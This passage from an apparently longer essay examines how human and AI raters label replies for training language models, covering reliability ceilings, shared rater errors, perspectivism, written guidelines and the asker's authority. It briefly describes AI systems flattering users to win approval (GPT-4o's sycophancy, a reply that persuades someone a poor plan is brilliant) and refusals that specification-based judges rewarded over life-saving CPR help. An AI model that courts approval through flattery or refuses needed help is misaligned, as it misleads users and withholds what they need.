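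Uto found almost exactly those figures for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with two raters per essay. An earlier automated scorer had reached 0.69 on the same collection, though it split the training and test essays differently. That score was above the level of a single human rater but well short of perfect.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applied Uto's method to a much larger panel of about 80 trained raters, who had scored recordings of English learners in conversation. Uehara's scorer combines measures of speech timing, such as pause length, with a language model's judgment of the transcript. Uehara did not fit the scorer to the human scores.

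| Fluency scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another, on average | 0.39 |
| One rater with the consensus, on average | 0.62 |
| The median rater with the consensus | 0.73 |
| The automated scorer with the consensus | 0.82 |
| A perfect scorer with the consensus | 0.99 |

The reliability of a single rater was 0.371, but the formula gives 0.979 for the average of 80. It also predicts that a typical rater's correlation with the consensus should be √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, close to the 0.62 that Uehara measured. The automated scorer agreed with the consensus better than 81% of the raters did, though the best rater's correlation with the consensus was 0.88.

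A model can predict a panel's average rating better than a typical member of the panel does, because averaging removes most of each person's quirks, while an individual rater still has them. This is what "better than human agreement" means. As Uehara points out, it doesn't mean that the scorer matches an 80-rater panel. It also doesn't show that the scorer judges fluency better than people do, because accuracy is measured against the raters' consensus. If the raters all marked down a certain accent unfairly, a scorer that did the same would look more accurate.

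### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If every rater scores essays with long words one point too high, the average of a thousand raters is also one point too high. Reliability doesn't reveal this shared error, because the formula counts anything the raters share as part of the true score. Uto acknowledges that if raters share a bias, even an ideal model may fall short of the calculated ceiling.

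The speech ratings show how hard this is to detect. Uehara's timing-based measure has a correlation of 0.69 with the panel's scores for logicality, although pauses and speaking speed are little direct evidence of logic. Fluent speakers may also tend to argue more logically, or fluent delivery may have made the raters think the arguments were better. The panel's averages had a reliability of around 0.98 on all ten criteria, and would be just as reliable under either explanation.

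Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on juries lists influences that jurors can share, such as evidence, concepts and a noisy or overheated room. Raters who work alone at home have usually read the same instructions and are looking at the same two replies. Passonneau and Carpenter mention that raters marking names in a collection of texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, so they agreed more often than their accuracy justified.

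*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that shared evidence limits how reliable a large jury can be. In its example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors conclude that the person must have been there. More jurors would make the same inference. Dietrich and List therefore assume that jurors are independent only given the evidence. Each juror probably interprets the evidence as an ideal observer would, but the evidence may be misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty as in Condorcet's theorem.

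Their model changes the calculation for raters who agree 73% of the time. Suppose the replies give an accurate impression of their quality on 90% of items and a misleading one on the other 10%, perhaps because the worse reply contains a convincing false citation. Raters read the impression correctly 84% of the time, so on misleading items they pick the better reply only 16% of the time.

| Raters voting | Right on fair items | Right on misleading items | Right overall |
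|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 84% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 87% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 90% |

On misleading items, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Yet two raters still agree on 73% of items, because raters who are right 16% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 84% of the time. If raters were independent, a unanimous vote of three would be right more than 99% of the time, but it is actually right 89% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method does not help, because it infers accuracy from the same patterns of agreement. It can even give a lower accuracy estimate to the one rater who checks the citation, if the others repeatedly agree on the wrong answer.

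Sometimes raters don't have enough evidence to determine the right answer. All three PostgreSQL raters saw the same six-word request. There may be a fact about what the asker wanted, but if six words don't settle it, a thousand raters can only establish what most people would guess. Realism about moral labels has a similar problem. If Enoch is right that the Greeks were mistaken about slavery, a panel of ancient Greeks would have produced consistent but wrong labels. Realism implies that a majority can be wrong, so it gives no reason to trust a majority vote without a separate argument that the raters are competent.

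Defenders of the view can reply that there can be right answers even when raters share errors, and that such errors are a reason to collect labels more carefully. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest jury theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They argue that it restores the importance of deliberation and education, which seem unnecessary if a big enough crowd is always right. In the example above, suppose raters check citations and the share of misleading items falls from 10% to 5%. Five raters are then right 92% of the time, more often than an unlimited number could be before. The Skywork team's rule that raters must look up factual claims works in the same way, by giving them better evidence.

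Using experts helps when raters make the same error out of ignorance, and using a varied panel helps when the error comes from a shared background. Clearer items may help more than either. Chew and colleagues analysed labels for 500 pairs of sentences, in which raters judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the labelling patterns and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. Still, differences between items accounted for much more of the variation in errors than differences between raters did, so rewriting the confusing sentences would probably have helped more than replacing the raters.

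Having raters discuss items is a riskier remedy. They can share information that only one of them had, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake, or settle on a private rule, as Lee's pairs of researchers did. To tell whether training or discussion has made a panel more accurate or only more uniform, researchers have to compare its answers with ones established in some other way, such as by a judge with access to better evidence.

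## The view that raters who disagree can each be right

For some labels, there is no better answer to check raters against. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked people which values they saw in social media posts. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they split over humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at people, while others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. A larger panel would measure more precisely how people split, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

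Perspectivists generalize from cases like this, and want developers to keep differing labels instead of voting some of them away.

### From crowd truth to perspectivism

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued early and bluntly against the idea that there is a single right answer. They had crowd workers and medical experts read sentences and say how two highlighted terms were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the wording which relation the sentence expressed.

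Stricter guidelines can hide such a split without resolving it. Aroyo and Welty give the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." Under one official set of guidelines, this places Lewinsky in the capital, although the natural reading is that she had left. Raters who followed the guidelines would agree on a label that many of them thought was wrong.

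Aroyo and Welty's alternative, crowd truth, is to show each sentence to many raters and keep the whole pattern of votes. They found that the pattern settled at about 15 raters per sentence, several times the number in most preference datasets. They give each sentence a clarity score, which is the number of votes for the most popular relation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. If ten raters each cast one vote for the same relation, clarity is 1. If they split evenly between two relations, it is 5/√50, or 0.71. They give less weight to unclear sentences when they train and test a model.

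Aroyo and Welty also claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. The gadolinium example doesn't support so broad a claim, since it shows only that one sentence leaves a choice open. If consensus made a label true, a lone dissenter would be wrong by definition, whereas perspectivists hold that a dissenter can be right. Aroyo and Welty say that raters would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels were valid for their time. Someone who agrees with Enoch about the ancient Greeks and slavery would say the earlier raters were mistaken.

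Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, turned the criticism into a research programme. They want developers to recruit varied raters, let each rater choose several labels or none, and record how confident each rater is. They argue that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. In one study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89%. But this figure is equally consistent with the view that each image has one right answer, because radiologists who each misread one image in nine would also match a correct majority about 89% of the time.

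Cabitza and colleagues call perspectivism weak when researchers collect many labels and then reduce them to one per item, and strong when they keep all the labels for training or testing. For the PostgreSQL pair, a weak perspectivist would gather the three votes and record a win for the command prompt, while a strong one would keep the two-to-one split. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define strong perspectivism as also requiring the model's output to reflect several perspectives. A team that trains on every label but builds an assistant that gives everybody the same answer meets only the first definition of strong perspectivism.

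Weak perspectivism is compatible with there being one right answer. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, counts the Dawid-Skene method as weak perspectivism because it treats raters differently but still produces a single label. In an earlier version of the Cabitza paper, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) suggest choosing between weak and strong perspectivism according to where a task falls on an "intersubjectivity spectrum", which runs from questions that nearly everyone would answer alike to questions whose answers depend heavily on the person. However, a task can also have low agreement because it is hard. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25. For such tasks they suggest giving more weight to reliable raters, which makes sense only if some answers are better than others.

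Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Plank proposes "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels. For example, if the question "Everything ok?" gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent," raters can defend labeling the reply as either a yes or a no. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, not variation, and accepts that some questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, have a single ground truth. These limits make Plank's claim more modest than Aroyo and Welty's, and easier to defend.

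Criticism of single labels has continued. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025 and called the single ground truth a "positivistic fallacy".

### Disagreement without a mistake

Perspectivists rely on an idea that philosophers have debated at length, mostly with examples about taste. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter, and neither would improve her beliefs by switching.

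People do treat such disputes differently from factual ones. If two people disagree about how many guests are in a room, they assume that at least one of them miscounted, and they may count again. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't look for an error. But Kölbel also gives a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless:

1. Suppose Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
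2. Suppose Matisse is not better. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Relativists avoid the problem by changing the third step. They hold that the claim "Matisse is better" can be true by Olivia's standard of taste and untrue by Felicity's, and that people make a mistake only when they believe something untrue by their own standard. Kölbel defends a form of relativism. Applied to labels, relativism would allow one rater to be right that the "mumbling pot" recipe is better and another to be right that it is worse.

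The main objection is that if neither person is wrong, they may not be disagreeing at all. If "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse", then Olivia and Felicity disagree no more than two people who give their own, different birthdays. Relativists like Kölbel reply that on their view Olivia accepts the same claim that Felicity rejects, and nobody could consistently do both at once.

*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) presses the objection further. Ordinary disagreement sometimes obliges people to reconsider, as when two equally careful people add up a bill and get different totals. The disagreements that relativists describe never oblige either side to reconsider, so perhaps they aren't disagreements. Wright reports in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement* (2021) that most theorists now reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. Wright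 also finds relativism unsatisfactory, but thinks faultless disagreement can be defended if truth amounts to different things in different subjects.

Other philosophers accept that neither person is at fault but deny that both are right. Davis calls this view divergentism in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*. On this view, two people may have all the relevant information, share the same standards and reason without fault, yet only one is right. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a flawless thinker who could so easily be wrong should have withheld judgment.

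Raters often have to choose a label because the form requires one, and they rarely have all the relevant information. All three PostgreSQL raters could have reasoned well from the six-word request, and at least one would still have misjudged what the asker wanted. That rater would be blameless, but the label would be wrong if the asker's intent is the standard. So perspectivists need to show that dissenting raters' labels are correct, not just that the raters were careful and sensible.

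The case for keeping conflicting labels may not depend on winning the argument about disagreement, however. If a label means "I prefer this reply", conflicting labels can both be true, which is reason enough to keep them. Plank's preference for the term "variation" fits this reading. But such a label is direct evidence only about the rater, not about the person who made the request. The reading also fits safety labels poorly, because a rater who marks a reply as harmful usually means that a colleague who marked it safe is wrong, and isn't just describing a personal reaction.

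### Evidence that disagreement has a pattern

If disagreement were only random error, the labels for an item should form one cluster around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Fifty crowd workers rated each pair on a slider from −50 to 50 for how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. Discarding unreliable workers and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

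For each pair, they set aside ten labels and fitted two models to the rest. One model used a single bell curve to represent random error around a true value, and a more flexible one could combine several curves. For 20% of the pairs, the flexible model gave a second curve more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the ten unseen labels better, so the extra clusters were not only due to who happened to respond. For one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. But most pairs had a single cluster, which suggests one label is a fair summary for most items.

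Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether raters split because they lacked context. They showed raters 300 pairs of related words, either alone, within sentences, or with a full paragraph. More context increased the disagreement, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that the text ruled out picnicking and others stayed neutral. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could also raise the variance. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than split them into clusters, and the flexible model's advantage roughly doubled between words and sentences.

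These results are good evidence against purely random error, but they have other possible explanations. When ratings pile up at one end of a slider and trail off toward the middle, their distribution is lopsided, and two bell curves can fit it better than one even if there is only one opinion. Two clusters can also appear because raters interpreted the instructions in two ways. Since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked for clusters one sentence pair at a time, their test does not establish that the same people agree with each other from pair to pair.

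Studies that record who the raters are can address that last point. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults, in four survey waves between 2022 and 2025. She used the ratings to train a classifier to predict which social and political groups would view an image more favourably. The classifier predicted that Republicans and conservatives would give more favourable ratings to the protest images that an earlier project had scored as more violent. Averaging the ratings would give a middling score and hide which groups liked which images.

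Individuals may also have consistent standards of their own. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 labels from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts, then adapted a model to each person using a few of their labels. People agreed with their personalized model more than with one another. This alone does not prove that people's differences are stable, because even an unpersonalized model can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

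For toxicity and safety labels, the pattern depends on which rater traits researchers examine. *Beyond Consensus* cites studies in which raters' political and racial attitudes correlated with their toxicity ratings, including their ratings of African American English, and another in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, report that race was important for predicting disagreement about hate speech in an earlier study, while gender and education were not. Knowing how people used social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem helped a great deal.

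Such a pattern shows that the labels are not random, but some of them may still be wrong. If raters split by political party over a false claim about vaccines, one side would be wrong even if the split were stable.

### Objections and replies

Perspectivists agree that some labels are mistakes. Even relativism about taste allows for mistakes. In Kölbel's example, a man thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and he might change his mind if he saw a photograph. It is hard to find mistaken labels without treating every departure from the majority as a mistake.

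Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences. They then label as low quality the workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying such workers. But the rule would also mislabel a careful person with unusual views, and it could miss two workers who always click the first option, since they agree with each other.

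Fleisig and colleagues suggest checks that depend less on agreement, such as including items that no reasonable person could disagree about, or showing raters the same item twice. They also warn that an apparent error can have a sensible cause. For example, Venezuelan workers labelling images seemed to make mistakes because the Spanish translations of some words covered slightly different objects from the English words.

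Critics can also object that demographic groups are a poor stand-in for perspectives. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate-speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modelled separately, did little to predict people's labels. *Beyond Consensus* warns against the ecological fallacy, which means inferring an individual's view from a group's average. Sirotkina responds by modelling several identities at once, because the division that matters varies from image to image. Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking raters about attitudes and experiences relevant to the task. They would still recruit people from many backgrounds, whether or not background predicts the labels, because they think those people should be heard.

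A harder problem is that a moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, so somebody's label prevails. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that most models produce a single output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it except by comparing it with the majority label. They reply that systems which write text have more options. If one rater wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, a new reply can satisfy both. An assistant could likewise shorten the PostgreSQL speech to a sentence and then show the command prompt.

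Developers could also give each user a different answer, but Fleisig and colleagues point out that this might mean supporting misinformation a user already believes. Separate answers don't help with a decision that affects everyone, such as whether to remove a comment. Perspectivism doesn't supply a rule for combining perspectives, which developers need when no output suits everybody.

What a system should do also depends on why raters split. Khurana and colleagues separate ambiguous inputs, which lack information that a reader needs, from "polyphonic" ones, on which people can reach different valid judgments. The statement "I hate boomers" is clear enough, but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Sirotkina makes a related distinction between disagreement that better design can reduce and disagreement that reflects people's identities. Together, their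 proposals suggest different treatments:

| Why raters split | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rating task | Is "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." a place or an organization? | Rewrite the instructions or categories |
| Unequal skill at a question with a checkable answer | Who is the president of South Africa? | Give accurate raters more weight and keep one label |
| Ambiguous input | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | Identify the possible readings, or ask which one applies |
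| Several valid perspectives | Is "I hate boomers" hate speech? | Keep the range of views and convey it |

The treatment has to fit the kind of disagreement. A survey of opinion about the PostgreSQL request would be tedious when one question to the asker could settle it, but no clarifying question would settle the dispute about boomers. The scheme is still mostly a proposal. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and found none that explicitly tested whether a model can identify which kind of subjectivity it faces, and none that studied how to present several perspectives without overwhelming the reader. Sirotkina also cautions that the boundaries between the categories are blurry and that many items belong to more than one.

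One objection to perspectivism is that it treats harmful views as legitimate. If every label is correct from the rater's own standpoint, then so, it seems, is the label of a rater who considers racist abuse harmless. Cabitza and colleagues want to give a voice to people who hold minority views, but a view that few raters share may come from a few bigots rather than a disadvantaged group.

In practice, perspectivists limit which labels they accept. Fleisig and colleagues say that raters could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Khurana and colleagues treat an overt call to exclude a group from society as hate speech, whatever individual raters think. Developers who rule out labels this way are applying a standard that doesn't depend on the rater's standpoint. A relativist can reply that nobody has to act on a view just because its holder is not mistaken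 by his own standards, and that developers may reject it by theirs. That is a fair answer to the charge that relativists must tolerate everything, but it lets developers override every other standpoint with their own. Fleisig and colleagues therefore ask developers to state their limits openly before they collect labels, so that other people can contest those limits. They add that majority voting also sets limits, but that these are harder to challenge because they are hard to pinpoint.

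## The view that a written standard or a better-placed judge fixes the answer

A developer who decides in advance which labels to reject already has part of a standard. Some researchers and philosophers go further and hold that something other than the raters' opinions determines the correct label. It could be a rule the developer has written, the wishes of the person who made the request, or the verdict of a judge who knows more and thinks more clearly than real raters. A label can then be wrong even if every rater gives it. The view doesn't require moral realism, because a company can enforce a rule about hate speech without claiming to have discovered what hatefulness really is.

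### Labelling by a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, raters say what they think, and the dataset works like an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the dataset creators' guidelines, whether or not the raters share it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets whose creators never chose between the two. OpenAI comes close to this in its guidelines for InstructGPT, where it ranks truthfulness above helpfulness and then asks raters which output they would rather receive.

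To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
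| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.) The control group shows that the agreement came from the detailed guidelines. Asking about criteria and supplying a definition made raters no more consistent than asking for their feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about. Without the guidelines, raters seem to have fallen back on their own views.

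A written rule also changes what disagreement means. Two people who give different descriptive labels may both be reporting their opinions accurately. If they give different prescriptive labels, Röttger and colleagues conclude that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. The developer can then retrain the rater or rewrite the guidelines. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, which is harder to do with a crowd's unstated opinions.

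Developers can't always get prescriptive labels by collecting facts and applying the rule themselves. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some raters judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Raters were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that made it one, perhaps because those judging violations were thinking about the penalty. A strict reader of the dress code would call this difference an error, but someone who thinks dress codes allow for exceptions might not.

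A rule can also produce labels that are correct by definition but wrong about the world. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counts as fresh only if images show the site before and after the impact. A crater that formed last year is therefore "not fresh" if no spacecraft had photographed the site earlier. Similarly, raters applied the hate speech guidelines consistently, with a kappa of 0.78, but they might have applied worse guidelines just as consistently.

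### Where the wording runs out

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reprints the rule for unclear requests from an April 2025 version. Under this rule, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking, and should usually attempt an answer. If a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the recommended reply is to ask whether the user means the team in San Francisco, New York or Japan. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the recommended reply lists some in Rochester, New York, and invites a correction. Both requests contain an ambiguous name, and a wrong guess would do little harm in either case. A rater who has studied both examples must still decide which of them the PostgreSQL request resembles.

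Legal philosophers disagree about such cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but the people who wrote it never thought about electric toy cars. Hart holds that the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the matter, so someone has to choose between the children's pleasure and the peace of the park. Ronald Dworkin argues in "Hard Cases" (1975) that a judge of superhuman skill, whom he calls Hercules, could work out which answer best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On Hart's view, raters who label a case that the rule doesn't settle are extending the standard, while on Dworkin's view their labels can be correct or incorrect, though it might take a judge as skilled as Hercules to tell which.

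In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) apply this debate to labelling. They say that raters need discretion when principles conflict or when no principle favours either reply. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply to a patient, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts, so a rater told to value both principles has to rank them.

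To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which reply each of 21 principles favoured in two public collections of safety comparisons. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the human label contradicted them 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but the raters had not been working from those principles, which the researchers chose afterwards. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which reply a principle favoured. The figures therefore don't show how often raters would break rules they had been given.

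Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a longer list of principles can't eliminate the need for judgment, because someone still has to decide which features of a case matter and which principle takes priority. That seems right, but a developer may only need the list to leave little to judgment.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to make labeling at Cisco more consistent by writing detailed definitions. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes rulings on cases such as fiction with no real target. To find gaps in the definitions, they had language models from different companies label the same conversations and looked for disagreements. An AI system traced each disagreement to a passage in the definitions and drafted a revision, which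 a person approved, changed or rejected.

With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 chatbot conversations. With the full documents, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. Even the first figures are low because most of these conversations were clearly harmless. Berlin and Swanda then compared three people with three models on 392 conversations from a safety test. All six used the full documents to judge whether there was an attempt to cause or obtain harm.

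| Category | Three people not unanimous, per 1,000 | Three models not unanimous, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

When most human raters disagreed with most models, the raters had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, even though the rules excluded these. Berlin and Swanda think such documents are too long for people to hold in mind, so they want models to apply the rules and people to decide what the rules should be. The numbers support using models for consistency, though models could also agree because they share a misreading.

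Some disagreement remains even when each criterion is clear. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme for sorting sentences in sales documents by the benefit they advertise. Each sentence was supposed to have one category, but nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. A sentence can advertise both lower costs and better safety, and defining "safety" more sharply won't settle which category it belongs in. The developer has to add a rule for breaking ties or allow two labels.

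Finding the cause of a disagreement would be easier if raters recorded which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't, though it mentions one project on antisemitism that required them to. If two raters cite the same rule but choose opposite labels, the rule is probably unclear. If they cite different rules, the developer may need to say which has priority.

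### How consistently models and people apply a published specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether different judges reach the same verdicts under OpenAI's Model Spec. They had AI models write requests that force a trade-off between two values. In one, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that promises, without caveats, a 50% saving from moving to the cloud. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was one of those five, then judged the replies. Each judge received the full Model Spec, the request and one reply, and classified the reply as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

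Across 5,000 replies, Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude was the strictest, flagging 48.1% of replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. But strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged every reply that o3 flagged, plus some others, the two would have differed over whether to flag about 13% of replies, but they disagreed on about 32%.

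After reading examples, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 found no false statements in it and passed it. Claude failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories violates the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, but Claude's assessment was that the user was entitled to have her own family's text transformed.

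The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more on everyday ones. But even if they agreed on which replies comply, some preference labels would remain undecided. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all the replies, although a user would probably find some much more useful than others. The PostgreSQL speech and the command prompt could likewise both comply with a specification that has no rule for choosing between them.

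There is less evidence about people. Ahmed and colleagues had three paid raters judge 60 replies against individual statements from the Model Spec. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.23, −0.02 and 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappas to high chance agreement, because most replies were compliant. With only 60 replies and few violations, a few labels can change kappa a lot, so this is weak evidence that people can't apply the document.

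Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats a rule's purpose. In one *SpecEval* test, a user whose friend was lying unconscious by a pool asked for detailed CPR instructions while waiting for an ambulance. Three models gave them. All the AI judges marked the replies as violations, because the Model Spec's statement on preventing imminent harm calls for disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges applied the statement literally and missed its intent. A developer who wrote the rule to save lives would presumably agree with Ahmed and colleagues, but the text alone supports the judges' reading.

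Lawyers call the two approaches textualism, which follows the wording, and purposivism, which follows the aim. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models how to interpret rules would make them more consistent. They took 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude and had five models judge whether chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the replies. That is a demanding test, since five judges who each independently gave the usual answer 90% of the time would still split on about 41% of replies. The researchers had also turned principles for choosing between two replies into requirements that every reply had to meet. One required each reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to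 an ordinary chatbot conversation.

For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, He and colleagues added one of 12 interpretive instructions, such as an instruction to read the rule narrowly or broadly. This usually reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the instructions helped. A developer can therefore make labels more consistent without changing the rule, but has to choose the interpretation on other grounds, because narrow and broad readings may each produce consistent labels that contradict the other's.

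### The authority of the person who asked

A rater who judges whether a reply does what the asker wanted is guessing at something the asker usually knows. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) connects this problem to research on "private states", such as emotions and opinions, and cites a study that compared the sarcasm writers intended with the sarcasm readers perceived. A reader who takes a sarcastic remark literally is wrong about what the writer meant, even if every other reader does the same.

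One remedy is to have people rate answers to their own questions. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease asked raters to supply queries from their recent searches, then compared these raters' judgments of the results with other people's. Thumbs-up buttons let chatbot companies easily collect such judgments from users. But OpenAI used these ratings before GPT-4o became overly flattering, so a user's approval can't settle every question about a reply.

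Askers often have no intention that covers the case. Suppose the PostgreSQL asker gets the command prompt and types a sentence in plain English. A real server would return a syntax error, while a tutor would explain the mistake. The asker may never have thought about which they wanted, just as whoever wrote Hart's park rule never thought about toy cars. If so, there was no earlier intention to report. Defenders of the asker's authority can reply that the system should ask, or guess and accept correction. The asker's answer then settles the matter because the request is theirs, even though they have only just made up their mind.

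Askers may also be unable to judge what they receive. The person beside the pool knows better than anyone that the goal is to save the friend, but may not know whether the instructions for chest compressions are right. Here it makes sense to let the asker define the goal and a medical expert judge whether the reply serves it. Dividing authority this way is harder when the asker has also chosen the means. The user preparing for the board meeting explicitly ruled out caveats, so a reply with none follows the instructions, but it could embarrass the user if a board member asks where the 50% came from. The board members also have an interest in accurate figures, and the asker's authority over the request doesn't extend to that interest.

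People can also change their minds when they see the result. The Model Spec gives the example of someone who wants a Valentine's Day card for her husband. Suppose she asks for something romantic, reads the draft and decides she would prefer a joke. She may not know whether the draft changed what she wanted or she wanted a joke all along and described it badly. If the draft changed what she wanted, both judgments were right when she made them. Otherwise, her second judgment is the better evidence.

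The later judgment has some claim to win because the asker has seen the card and still has to send it. But if it wins, a system could earn good labels by changing what people want instead of giving them what they wanted. A flattering reply can persuade someone that a poor business plan is brilliant, and that person may sincerely approve of the reply. Defenders can exclude such cases by counting only approval that is informed and free of manipulation, but this changes the standard from what the asker says to what the asker would say under better conditions.

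### Ideal judges

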